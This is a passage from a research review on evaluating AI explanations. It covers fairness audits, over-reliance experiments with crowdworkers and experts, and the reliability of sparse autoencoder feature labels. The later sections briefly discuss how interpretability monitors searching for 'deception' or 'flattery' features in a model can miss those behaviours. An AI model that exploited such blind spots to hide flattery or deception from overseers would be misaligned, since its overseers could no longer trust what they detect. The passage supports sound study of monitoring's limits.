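Even with access, changing race alone does not detect variables that stand in for race. The two models from the invented city show the problem:

| | Model that uses race | Model that uses address |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs that change when only race changes | 1,000 of 1,000 | 0 of 1,000 |
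| Black defendants classed as risky | 100% | 96% |
| White defendants classed as risky | 0% | 4% |

The address model passes the test perfectly, although it treats the two groups almost as differently as the race model does. Comparing the model's results for the two groups immediately reveals the difference, but not what causes it or whether it is justified. Popoola and Sheppard describe several standards for such comparisons. One requires the model to class the same share of each group as risky, while another requires equal shares only among people who later had the same outcome. If the groups really reoffend or miss court at different rates, a model generally can't meet all the common standards at once.

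Under another standard, counterfactual fairness, a model is fair if its output would stay the same had the person's race been different, along with everything that race had affected. If race influenced where people could live, the address would have to change too, and the address model would fail. To apply this standard, an auditor needs a theory of what race affects, which the data alone can't supply. Some versions also require deciding which effects a model may legitimately use.

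Popoola and Sheppard conclude that post-hoc explanations cannot certify that a model's reasoning is fair. Their conclusion is convincing for questions about what race affects in the world, which need causal assumptions. Whether the model uses a particular defendant's recorded race is a narrower question, which an auditor with access to the model can answer by running it, without a post-hoc explanation.

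## What studies with simplified tasks and crowdworkers can show

The bail experiment used law students in place of judges, and most experiments on over-reliance have used people even further from the job being studied. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 recruited lay people or crowdworkers, and about 45% set tasks unrelated to the participants' expertise. Seven used a simulated AI instead of a working model. These choices make experiments cheaper and easier to control, but they leave it uncertain how far the results apply to doctors or data scientists at work.

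### Predicting the AI's answer and making the decision

Many experiments use a proxy task, an artificial task that stands in for the decision people would really make. A common one is to predict the model's output from its explanation, as participants did in the experiment with shifted heatmaps. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) tested whether results from such a task predict what happens when people make the decision themselves.

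In one study, crowdworkers saw 24 photographs of plates of food. A simulated AI, right 75% of the time, judged whether fat made up more than a given share of the nutrients on each plate. For half the plates, the explanation was four other plates the AI considered similar. For the other half, it was a list of the ingredients the AI had recognised.

In the proxy task, 183 people saw the true fat content and predicted what the AI would decide. In the decision task, 102 people judged the fat content themselves. Of these, 65 saw the AI's recommendation with explanations, 19 saw the recommendation alone, and 18 worked without the AI.

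| | Similar plates | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| **Proxy task** | | |
| Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Preferred this AI | 62% | 38% |
| Predictions correct | 64% | 64% |
| **Decision task** | | |
| Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Preferred this AI | 37% | 63% |
| Decisions correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Decisions correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

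People trusted and preferred the similar plates in the proxy task and the list of ingredients in the decision task. Ratings from the decision task were no better as a guide to performance. A designer who followed them would have chosen the list, but people accepted 52% of wrong recommendations with the list and 37% with the similar plates. The accuracy of people's predictions in the proxy task did not reflect this difference.

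Buçinca and colleagues think the reversal happened because a proxy task forces people to study the explanation, while people making a decision can skip it. They suspect that the list took more thought to use, so people avoided the effort by accepting the recommendation. They also asked 11 people, mostly graduate students, to do the decision task while thinking aloud. Eight of the 11 preferred the similar plates, as most people had in the proxy task. Talking may have made them pay more attention to the explanations, though a group this small could also differ from the crowdworkers by chance. The data scientists at the Dutch bank also thought aloud, which may have made them pay more attention too.

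The two tasks also differed in that people in the proxy task knew the true fat content and earned $2 for about seven minutes instead of $5 for about ten. The team repeated both experiments with almost the same set-up and got the same main results, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but both rounds used only one topic and one pair of explanation types. The 15-point difference on wrong recommendations is also small for any one person, because each person saw about three wrong recommendations per type of explanation and the difference therefore amounts to less than half a plate.

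The participants also knew little about the subject. Those without AI were right 46% of the time, slightly worse than guessing, so few could have overruled the AI from their own knowledge. A dietitian might have caught its mistakes with either explanation. The comparison between the two explanations also doesn't show that providing explanations increased over-reliance. Overall accuracy was higher with explanations (74%) than with the recommendation alone (68%).

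Proxy tasks are still useful. Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019), in *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, a review for the US defence research agency DARPA, recommend combining prediction tasks with interviews to study people's mental models of an AI. They add that researchers need to measure how well the person and the AI perform together. Predicting a model's outputs is close to the real work of an auditor whose job is to find out how the model behaves. It is not close to the work of a doctor, who may be able to predict a model's output and still accept it when it is wrong.

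### Tutors and crowdworkers on the same task

*AI Knows Best* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) directly compared people with and without relevant training. The participants were 47 professionally trained tutors and 48 people from Prolific, a site where researchers pay members of the public to take part in studies. Everyone took a short course on effective praise, which credits a student's effort instead of ability. They then judged whether tutors' messages to students met that standard.

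The language model GPT-4 labelled each message as effective or not. Depending on the condition, participants saw no label, the label alone, or the label with highlighted phrases, written reasoning or both. Each condition had 20 messages, and the AI's label was wrong for four of them. Two senior tutors and a learning scientist had decided the correct labels.

| Display | Wrong labels accepted, tutors | Wrong labels accepted, Prolific | Right labels rejected, tutors | Right labels rejected, Prolific |
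|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI (errors on comparable messages) | 51.6% | 53.6% | 25.1% | 22.3% |
| Label only | 66.0% | 75.5% | 20.6% | 13.4% |
| Label and highlighting | 65.4% | 79.2% | 20.2% | 9.9% |
| Label and reasoning | 75.0% | 79.7% | 15.6% | 11.5% |
| Label, highlighting and reasoning | 71.8% | 83.9% | 16.0% | 8.3% |

When shown only the AI's labels, tutors were less inclined than Prolific workers to agree with the AI in general, but only slightly better, if at all, at telling when it was wrong. They accepted 66.0% of wrong labels, compared with 75.5% for Prolific workers, but they also accepted fewer of the right ones. Tutors accepted 79.4% of right labels, about 13 points more than they did of wrong ones, while for Prolific workers the difference was about 11 points. The tutors' lower acceptance of wrong labels is therefore weak evidence that expertise protects people. Since the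 AI was right 80% of the time, the tutors' scepticism lowered their accuracy. Across all conditions they averaged 71.2%, compared with 74.7% for Prolific workers.

It is also doubtful that the tutors were experts at this task. Without AI, they judged 69.6% of messages correctly, compared with 71.4% for Prolific workers. The tutors' average age was 22, and the course at the start may have removed any advantage they had. The experiment shows how people with a relevant job but no greater skill respond to advice. People who are clearly better at the task than the public, such as the senior tutors who set the right answers, might respond differently.

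When shown written reasoning, tutors accepted 75.0% of wrong labels and Prolific workers accepted 79.7%, a difference that was not statistically significant. This does not establish that persuasive text removes the protection that expertise gives, because the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 5 points in the opposite direction to 14 points, which includes the 9.5-point gap found with labels alone. When participants saw highlighting as well as reasoning, the gap was 12 points and significant.

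The evidence is stronger for the effect of reasoning on the two groups combined. Reasoning made people accept more wrong labels and reject fewer right ones, with no significant effect on accuracy, much as explanations had done for crowdworkers judging beer reviews. Adding reasoning to the label raised acceptance of wrong labels by 9 points among tutors and 4 among Prolific workers. An experiment with Prolific workers alone would therefore have overestimated how often tutors accept wrong labels, but it would have correctly shown that reasoning makes them accept more.

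### Error rates in the laboratory

Experimenters need wrong outputs to measure over-reliance, so they include many, often between a fifth and a half of all cases. A model good enough for a hospital to use might be wrong far less often. If it were wrong once in 50 cases, a participant would have to judge 200 cases to see four errors, which would take nearly seven hours at two minutes each.

A high error rate inflates the number of mistakes people accept but may understate how likely they are to accept each one. Vasconcelos and colleagues proposed a cost-benefit account in which checking is less useful when mistakes are rare, so people who rarely see one have good reason to check less.

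As an invented example, suppose a quarter of outputs are wrong in the laboratory and people accept half of those, while at work 2% are wrong and people accept 90% of those. In 1,000 cases, they would accept 125 wrong outputs in the laboratory and 18 at work. The rate of over-reliance would be nearly twice as high at work, but it would do much less damage. This argument rests on the cost-benefit account, not on an experiment that varied only the error rate.

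The order of errors also matters. Chen and colleagues made the AI's first five labels correct in every condition so that participants would not lose confidence in it. Participants probably accepted more of the later wrong labels than they would have if the AI had erred at the start. This design reasonably imitates working with a model that people have already found reliable, but it is a poor imitation of working with a new one.

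### Stakes, time pressure and feedback

Few participants lose anything by accepting a wrong answer. *Incentive-Tuning* (2026) points out that researchers struggle to reproduce the stakes of real decisions with people recruited from platforms where money is the main incentive. A crowdworker paid the same for any answer has little reason to check, so low stakes should exaggerate over-reliance.

However, professionals often have less time, which has the opposite effect. In the tutoring experiment, people took about six or seven seconds per message with the label alone and 10 to 13 seconds with an explanation. Chen and colleagues ask whether a busy teacher working late would read the explanation at all. If not, the experiment may have underestimated how often teachers would accept a wrong label without reading the explanation, and overestimated the explanation's effect.

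Experiments also tend to force a choice that professionals could postpone. A doctor can order another test and a data scientist can ask a colleague. Without those options, some people who doubt an output will accept it anyway, so a forced choice can exaggerate over-reliance.

The lack of feedback in experiments probably has the same effect when the workers being studied would normally find out how their cases turned out. Bansal's participants, who learned the right answer after each review, apparently came to distrust the AI after it made obvious mistakes about books. But some professionals get feedback late or never. A judge who keeps a defendant in jail does not find out whether that person would have returned to court, so an experiment without feedback is realistic for decisions like that.

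### Minutes in place of months

*Examining the effect of explanation on satisfaction and trust* (Alam and Mueller, 2021) simulated six weeks of medical care in about 20 minutes. Eighty undergraduates from an introductory psychology course played patients with stomach complaints. A simulated AI first diagnosed irritable bowel syndrome, then changed the diagnosis to coeliac disease. The students solved short crosswords between the simulated weeks.

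One group of students saw an explanation of each AI decision, with a chart of how likely each disease was. These explanations improved satisfaction mainly while the AI was changing its diagnosis, and had little effect before or after. Another group started with a tutorial warning that the AI tried the most likely diagnosis first and could be wrong. The tutorial did not improve weekly satisfaction, but by the end those students understood the AI's method better than students who received no explanation. An experiment that ended after the first week would have missed most of both effects.

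Those are ratings by students who were not ill, so they don't measure over-reliance. They do show that the apparent value of an explanation can depend on when researchers ask about it. None of the 51 medical imaging studies that Ud Din and colleagues reviewed examined whether, over time, clinicians got better at judging when to rely on AI, tired of reading explanations, or lost skill.

Participants use the model only briefly, so these studies could overstate over-reliance if people would learn over time where the model fails, or understate it if people would become complacent after months of correct outputs.

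### Trust ratings and behaviour

Questionnaires are easy to administer, and 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used ratings alongside measures of behaviour. Ratings alone can exaggerate over-reliance, because trust may rise without changing decisions. They can also hide it, because people may follow advice they say they distrust.

*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (Gomez, Smith and colleagues, 2024) found the second pattern. In the study, 121 American doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants decided remotely whether patients had strep throat. Each person judged four cases with the Centor score, a standard rule based on age and symptoms, and four with a mock-up AI. Each AI diagnosis came with the AI's performance figures, a chart of the signs that had contributed to the diagnosis, or photographs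 of similar throats.

| | Centor score | AI with performance figures | AI with contributing signs | AI with similar cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the advice | 42% | 69% | 63% | 76% |
| Trust (1 to 7) | 4.95 | 4.65 | 4.62 | 4.82 |
| Healthy patients sent for a test | 30% | 45% | 51% | 40% |

Clinicians agreed with the AI more often than with the Centor score but trusted it less, and the difference in trust was significant in two of the three groups. Those two groups also sent significantly more healthy patients for a confirmatory test. These findings are compatible because the clinicians had to give a diagnosis. They gave the one the AI suggested and asked for a test because they were unsure of it. Both trust ratings and agreement rates were needed to show how much the AI influenced diagnoses even though clinicians doubted it.

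Self-ratings of understanding have a similar weakness. Ud Din and colleagues describe a study in which 27 ophthalmologists saw six types of AI output and often overestimated how well they had understood it.

### Advice that is always right

The AI in the strep-throat experiment was right in every case, so accuracy and agreement with the AI were the same measure, and the experiment could not detect over-reliance. Clinicians shown similar cases, for example, identified 62% of the infected patients and 90% of the healthy ones, which average to the 76% agreement in the table. The improvement in accuracy that Gomez and colleagues report is therefore also an increase in willingness to follow the AI. If those clinicians had been equally willing to follow wrong advice, they would have accepted about three quarters of it. They might have noticed the mistakes instead, but the experiment could not test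 this. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and say they used only correct advice to keep the study short.

The comparison with the Centor score also favors the AI. The AI stated "positive" or "negative" outright, whereas the score gave infected patients a probability of 11% to 17%, and the researchers counted "positive" as agreement with the score. A clinician who saw a probability of 15% and reasonably answered "negative" was therefore counted as disagreeing with the score and missing an infection. Clinicians using the score identified only 10% of infected patients. Because no group saw the AI's diagnosis without supporting information, the experiment also can't separate the effect of the explanations from that of the advice.

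### How common these weaknesses are

Ud Din and colleagues rated only eight of their 51 studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. The rating depends heavily on sample size, because they put every study with fewer than ten clinicians in the high-risk group, however well designed. They call their thresholds somewhat arbitrary, and their counts of low, moderate and high risk add up to 52 rather than 51. Still, small samples are a problem in this field, where the median study had ten clinicians.

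A study can have a low risk of bias without measuring over-reliance. One of the eight low-risk studies was a survey of 97 clinicians' opinions. Another was a well-designed experiment with 118 participants who were not medical experts, despite the review's subject. Of all 51 studies, 21 recorded what clinicians or other specialists thought of explanations without measuring whether the explanations changed their diagnoses. Only four took place with real patients or in nearly real conditions.

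Many explanation methods may never have been tested with people. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025) found 18,254 papers on explainable AI in a database. Only 253 had a phrase such as "user evaluation" or "human experiment" in the title or abstract, and 128 of those, or 0.7% of the total, reported a study with people.

That percentage is almost certainly too low, because the search counts every paper without such a phrase as untested. It would apparently miss the paper by Buçinca and colleagues, whose abstract describes two online experiments without using one. Suh and colleagues reply that even a tenfold error would raise the figure only to 7%. But they also cite a review of 300 papers from leading conferences, one in five of which tested methods with users, so the error may be larger. Even at one in five, most papers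 would offer no evidence about how people respond to the explanations they propose.

Thirteen of the 128 studies did not report how many people took part. Many asked participants little more than whether they found the method explainable, or compared it with an obviously worse explanation. Such tests can show that people like a tool, but not whether they rely on it too much.

### Whether control requires simple tasks

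Researchers who use simplified tasks can reply that they need control to identify causes. In a working hospital, many things change at once and the right diagnosis may not be known for weeks. When 45 emergency physicians saw heatmaps during routine care and kept their diagnoses, nobody could tell whether they distrusted the AI, lacked time or already agreed with it. To attribute a change to an explanation, researchers have to randomize who sees it and know which outputs are wrong. They can't plant wrong advice in real patients' care.

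The reply justifies random assignment and invented cases, but not proxy tasks or lay participants. Jabbour and colleagues assigned heatmaps at random and still had hospital clinicians make the kind of diagnosis they make at work. Cost is the main obstacle to running more studies like this. Buçinca and colleagues accept that realistic experiments are expensive and could slow research, and they call for cheaper methods that predict what happens in practice.

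Crowdworkers cost less to recruit than experts, so studies can include more of them and measure effects more precisely. If ten clinicians were split into two equal groups, and their over-reliance varied as much as the tutors' did with labels alone, the margin of error on the difference between the groups would be about 30 points. With 309 participants, the average in the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the margin would be about 5 points. A small study of experts can easily miss an effect that a large study of crowdworkers would detect.

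Results from crowdworkers are more likely to apply to experts when the task needs no special knowledge. In one of Buçinca's examples, the AI mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce. Anyone who looked at the similar plates could see the mistake, so a dietitian would have had little advantage in spotting it. But if a heatmap highlights the spine in a case of suspected pneumonia, a lay person may not know that the spine is irrelevant. An experiment using such heatmaps with crowdworkers would probably overestimate how often doctors accept the wrong diagnosis.

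Researchers could test whether results from crowdworkers hold for experts by giving both groups the same materials, as Chen and colleagues did. A large sample of crowdworkers would give a precise estimate of the explanation's effect, and a smaller sample of experts would show whether the effect has the same direction and roughly the same size. The experts would need to be measurably better than the crowdworkers at the task without AI, which the tutors were not.

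## What a sparse autoencoder feature label does and does not show

A SHAP plot describes input variables that already have names, such as age or income. Researchers who study the inside of a language model start with long lists of unnamed numbers, in which a single position, called a neuron, often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) breaks those numbers down into features, and a person or another language model then gives each feature a short label, such as "legal terminology". A safety researcher who later searches the features by label relies on the labeler's interpretation of them.

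### From activations to features

For each token (a word or part of a word) that a language model processes, every layer produces an activation, which is a list of $n$ numbers written $\mathbf{x}$. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, set out the standard calculation. The SAE's encoder turns the activation into a longer list of feature strengths, $\mathbf{z}$:

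$$\mathbf{z} = f(W_{\text{enc}}\,\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}})$$

The SAE learns the weights $W_{\text{enc}}$ and $\mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}$ in training. The function $f$ sets most of the strengths to zero. One common version replaces negative numbers with zero, while another, TopK, keeps only the $k$ largest numbers. The decoder then tries to rebuild the activation. It multiplies each feature's strength $z_j$ by that feature's direction $\mathbf{d}_j$ and adds the results:

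$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \sum_j z_j\,\mathbf{d}_j + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$$

Training reduces a loss with two parts:

$$\text{loss} = \lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j |z_j|$$

The first part measures the error in the rebuilt activation. The second part grows as more features activate or as they activate more strongly, and the researcher sets its weight, $\lambda$. For Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs that rewrote 2,304 numbers using 73,728 features, with about 80 to 320 active at a time.

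Suppose an activation has only two numbers, (3, 4), and the SAE has three directions: A is (1, 0), B is (0, 1) and C is (0.6, 0.8). The SAE could rebuild the activation exactly as either 3A + 4B or 5C, but the penalty is $7\lambda$ for A and B and $5\lambda$ for C, so training favours C. Which features count as present therefore depends on the preference for few features as well as on the activation.

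The training loss does not measure whether a feature matches a human concept or whether the model uses it. Researchers expect a match because of the superposition hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction, with few concepts active at once. If that is right, a sparse description should tend to find those directions.

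### From features to labels

To label a feature, researchers run the model on a large collection of text, record how strongly the feature activates on each token, and collect the passages with the strongest activations. A person or a prompted language model then writes a label describing what the passages have in common. Because a sparse autoencoder can have tens of thousands of features, language models now write most labels.

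A language model can also score the labels. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) describes three methods. In detection, the scoring model uses a label to predict which passages activate the feature. In fuzzing, it predicts whether the tokens marked in a passage are ones that activate the feature. In simulation, it predicts how strongly the feature activates. Researchers often report detection and fuzzing results as an AUROC, the chance that the scorer ranks a random correct example above a random incorrect one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

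People have to make a judgement at every stage:

| Stage | What someone has to decide |
|---|---|
| Training the SAE | Which layer to study, how many features to allow and how sparse to make them |
| Collecting examples | Which texts to use, and whether to include weak activations |
| Writing the label | What the examples have in common, and how broadly to describe it |
| Scoring the label | Which passages to test it on, and what score is good enough |

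The third stage leaves the most room for a plausible mistake. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) reports that human annotators often labelled features by topic, such as text about politics, and overlooked grammar, such as plural nouns. If all the strongest examples are political sentences with plural nouns, the labels "politics" and "plural nouns" fit equally well.

### One neuron with three meanings

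Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues found this problem before researchers applied SAEs to language models. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), they studied individual neurons in the final layer of BERT, an earlier language model from Google. They ran BERT on several collections of text and read the sentences that activated each neuron most strongly.

The Quora sentences that activated neuron 221 most strongly were questions about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, the sentences that activated it most strongly described historical events and began with a date. In a collection of novels, they described characters taking something out of a pocket, coat or briefcase. A researcher who used only one of these collections would have had a clear and consistent label, and no sign that it was incomplete.

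To find out how common this was, the team looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences. Some sets contained the sentences that most strongly activated a neuron, others contained those that most strongly activated a random direction (an arbitrary mixture of neurons), and the rest contained random sentences. Two annotators judged each set, knowing which collection it came from but not whether its sentences were random.

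| Source of the ten sentences | Both annotators found a pattern | Only one did | Neither did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 neurons | 80% | 8% | 12% |
| 33 random directions | 82% | 18% | 0% |
| 29 random sets of sentences | 14% | 38% | 48% |

Annotators rarely agreed on a pattern in random sets of sentences, so the patterns they did find were mostly real similarities between sentences. But they found patterns for random directions as often as for neurons. A clear pattern in the sentences that activate a neuron most strongly is therefore poor evidence that BERT uses that neuron to represent the concept.

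Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this partly to BERT placing similar sentences close together. As a result, the ten sentences farthest along almost any direction are likely to resemble one another. Each dataset also occupies its own region, so the sentences farthest along a direction differ between datasets. Differences between annotators also contributed, with one reporting an average of 0.56 patterns per direction and another 1.6, though they did not all judge the same directions.

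Some patterns held across collections. In any one collection, for up to 30% of neuron-word pairs, the word became steadily more or less common as the neuron's activation rose. Only 1.9% of pairs showed a steady trend in all four collections, but that is far more than chance would produce.

The team studied neurons, and researchers adopted SAEs partly because neurons mix unrelated concepts. An SAE feature may well keep its meaning better than a neuron does from one collection to another. But its label still comes from the examples that activate it most strongly in a particular collection, so the team's advice to check an interpretation on several collections also applies to SAE features.

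### High scores for random networks

If feature labels score well even when a network has learned nothing, their scores can't show that a feature reflects learning. Heap and colleagues tested whether this happens with Pythia, a family of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the original models and on copies whose parameters they replaced with random numbers, then had a language model label and score 100 features from each SAE.

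The fuzzing scores for random and trained networks were similar in many settings, especially with the larger models. The scores fell to about chance only in a control where the researchers gave each token a new random representation every time it appeared.

A random network can get high scores because it responds consistently to the same word. If a feature fires only on "Tuesday", the label "Tuesday" is accurate, even if the network has learned nothing about days of the week. Heap and colleagues found that features in the random networks tended to fire on one or a few tokens. In the trained models, features in later layers were less tied to particular tokens, which suggests that they represented something more abstract, but the scores did not reflect this difference.

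Given Heap and colleagues' results, a high score shows only that the label predicts when the feature fires, which could be true of a feature that does not depend on training. They say explicitly that the results do not mean SAEs fail to find what a trained model has learned. The gap between trained and random networks was wider in smaller models, and earlier researchers had found clear differences in a one-layer model and in models trained on chess.

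Korznikov and colleagues left the language model intact and randomised part of the SAE. In one version they fixed the feature directions at random values, in another they fixed the encoder's weights, and in a third they let each direction move only a limited distance from its random starting point. They then compared these partly random SAEs with fully trained ones:

| Measure | Partly random SAEs | Fully trained SAEs |
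|---|---|---|
| Share of variation in activations reproduced | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Automated label score | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting known concepts from a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing a fact without changing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

At least the reconstruction figure appears to come from the third version, which was less random than it sounds. Each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting point, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. That still allows a similarity of 0.6 with another direction selected by training. Two random directions in a 2,304-dimensional space typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so these SAEs could learn a great deal. The comparison gives more reason to doubt the measures than the features.

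Korznikov and colleagues also generated synthetic data from 3,200 known features to check whether SAEs found them. In the more realistic setting, where some features were much rarer than others, four types of SAE reproduced 71% of the variation in the data. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features, mostly the most common ones. TopK recovered 43%, and nearly all of them when every feature was equally common. An SAE can therefore reconstruct data well without finding the right features, and it is most likely to miss the rare ones. This matters to safety researchers, who often look for behaviour that a model rarely shows.

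### Features that change between training runs

The features also depend on the random seed used in training. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in their seed. They matched each feature in one SAE with a partner in the other, and counted it as shared if the two had a similarity of at least 0.7 in both the encoder and the decoder. A pair trained on a small Pythia model shared 42% of its features, and a pair trained on Meta's Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Among nine SAEs trained on the Pythia model, about 35% of the features in any one appeared in none of the others.

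Shared features had better label scores on average, but some unshared ones also scored well. One unshared feature scored 0.865 with a label about abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Paulo and Belrose picked such examples for their high scores, so these examples are not typical, but they show that a convincing label does not guarantee that a second SAE would contain the same feature.

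Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*. With TopK SAEs on a language model, they found an average similarity of about 0.80 between matched features from different runs. This can fit with the 30%, which is the share of features that exceed a similarity threshold. If a third of the features matched perfectly and the rest had a similarity of just under 0.7, the average would be about 0.80. But Paulo and Belrose found TopK less consistent than SAEs trained with the penalty in the loss above, while Song and colleagues found it more consistent on synthetic data.

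The features from one run are not a complete list of what a model represents. A researcher might search the labels for "deception" and find nothing, even though another run would have produced such a feature.

### Detecting a concept and changing an output

If SAE features capture the concepts a model uses, they should be useful in practice. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* with probes, small classifiers that detect a property of a text from the model's activations. They collected 113 tasks, such as recognising whether a headline ran on a front page, and compared probes that used SAE features with simple methods such as logistic regression on the original activations.

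With plenty of data, the SAE probe looked best on 14 of the 113 tasks, but giving researchers the option of using it slightly lowered average performance on new examples. Having that option didn't meaningfully improve performance when data were scarce, when one answer was much rarer than the other, or when some of the training answers were wrong. The SAE probes also often did worse than logistic regression when the test examples differed from the training examples, such as by being in another language.

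One reason may be that a property is often spread over many features. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) looked for SAE features in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, that indicated whether a statement was correct. No single feature explained as much as 6% of the variation, while a probe on the whole activation explained more than 35%. The SAE came from a layer that was not the best for probes, which may have widened the gap. Still, someone who relied on the feature with the most promising label would have missed most of the available information.

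A feature that detects a concept may also have little influence on what the model does. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) gives an example in which two numbers in an activation are always equal in natural text, but the output depends only on the second. The first number predicts the output perfectly, yet changing it alone has no effect. Studying more natural text would not reveal this, because the two numbers never differ there.

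They found similar gaps in real models. Gemma-2-9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the next word after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the feature that their discovery method ranked first barely changed the probability, while removing the one it ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. They chose this example afterwards as an illustration, but the broader tests agree with it. Across four models, they removed features one at a time and compared two ways of predicting whether the output would rise or fall. Predictions from the gradient, which measures how sensitive the output is to small changes in the activation, were right in 91–97% of cases where removal had any effect. Predictions from the correlation between the feature and the output were right in only 17–35%.

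Guo and colleagues counted a prediction of no change as wrong, and their correlation used only the last token, where many features never fire, so the lower figures do not mean that correlation is worse than tossing a coin. The study also covered only one layer of each model and short tasks such as naming capitals and adding numbers. It tested statistical scores rather than verbal labels, but a label written from a feature's strongest examples rests on the same sort of evidence. It describes when the feature fires and does not show what happens if someone changes it. These labels often name the parts of an attribution graph, so a reader who takes them as descriptions of what features do can misread a whole chain of influences.

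### A label that fits 95% of the examples

Suppose a safety team finds a feature labelled "flattery" and wants to know whether a model flatters its users. The label fits 19 of the 20 strongest activations, and those are the examples on the screen. A more careful check gives a different picture:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| The 20 strongest activations | 19 contain flattery (95%) |
| 100 activations sampled across the whole range | 40 contain flattery (precision 40%) |
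| 500 passages known to contain flattery | The feature fires on 300 (recall 60%) |

Precision is the share of activations that fit the label, and recall is the share of the concept's uses on which the feature fires. The 95% figure describes only the feature's strongest activations, so the reader cannot work out precision or recall from it. Counting only strong activations would raise precision, but the feature would then miss even more flattery.

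The team might want to conclude that the model did not flatter anyone whenever the feature stayed silent. Suppose it checks 10,000 passages, of which 500 contain flattery:

| | Feature fires | Feature silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery | 300 | 200 | 500 |
| No flattery | 450 | 9,050 | 9,500 |
| Total | 750 | 9,250 | 10,000 |

Of the 9,250 passages where the feature is inactive, 200 (2.2%) still contain flattery. Inactivity lowers the chance of flattery from 5% to 2.2%, which is useful evidence but far from proof that a passage contains none. A team that assumed every inactive passage was free of flattery would miss 200 of the 500 cases.

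More passages help only if the misses are unrelated. A feature that independently missed 40% of cases would miss ten in a row about once in 10,000 attempts. But SAEs can miss whole categories. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) describes absorption, in which a general feature such as "math" does not fire because a more specific one such as "algebra" fires instead. If a feature for praise of someone's writing had absorbed part of "flattery", the flattery feature might not fire on compliments about essays, however many were tested.

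The behaviour could also depend on the part of the activation that the SAE does not reproduce, which was about 15% of the variation for the fully trained SAEs in the comparison above. A feature that fires on flattery in the model's input might not fire when the model's output is flattering. To find out whether the behaviour is absent, a team has to test for it directly.

Labels can also have low precision and recall. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4's labels for neurons in GPT-2 XL against the strict standard that a neuron should fire on all texts that refer to the concept and on no others. Even the labels with the highest confidence had high error rates, and the neurons had little or no causal effect on how the model used the concept. Labels for SAE features may be more accurate, because neurons are harder to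 describe.

### The case for feature labels

Readers can often predict correctly from an SAE feature's label whether the feature will fire. In *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), five medical experts each read the labels of 30 features from a system that searches medical texts. For each feature, they saw one passage and judged whether the feature would fire on it, without seeing the answer. Their averaged judgements were right for 27 of the 30 passages. In all three errors, the feature fired when the experts expected it not to.

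The researchers drew the features from the 60 with the highest scores, so this is a fair test of labels at their best but less informative about ordinary features. It may also reveal little about recall. If the 15 passages that did not activate the features were chosen at random, few would have come close to fitting the labels.

Crowdworkers in *Sparse Feature Circuits* rated SAE features as significantly easier to interpret than neurons. Randomly chosen features averaged 52.8 out of 100, while features involved in two of the model's tasks averaged 62.3 for one task and 81.5 for the other. The features researchers study most closely may therefore be easier to interpret than average.

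Two studies also suggest that automated scorers agree with people. In *C$^{2}$R* (2026), three annotators predicted when 30 features would fire, and their answers matched a language model's 97.3% of the time. In *From Input to Output* (2026), two researchers with experience of SAEs rated how plausible the interpretations of 40 features were. One researcher's pass-or-fail decisions matched the automated score for 38 features, and the other's for 37. These results justify using a language model to save human effort. They do not resolve the objection from random networks, because people would presumably also agree that a "Tuesday" feature in a random network fires on "Tuesday".

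Intervention tests are stronger evidence because researchers change something and observe the result. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) made pairs of images that differed in exactly one attribute and checked whether the feature matched to that attribute responded. This can reveal that a feature tracks something else in the picture. SAEs with more features sometimes did worse. Interventions also need careful interpretation, since partly random SAEs edited facts as successfully as trained ones. Researchers also disagree about related methods that alter larger parts of an activation. Makelov and colleagues (2023) argued that such tests can themselves create illusions. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) responded that this definition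 of an illusion would also rule out intuitive and desirable explanations.

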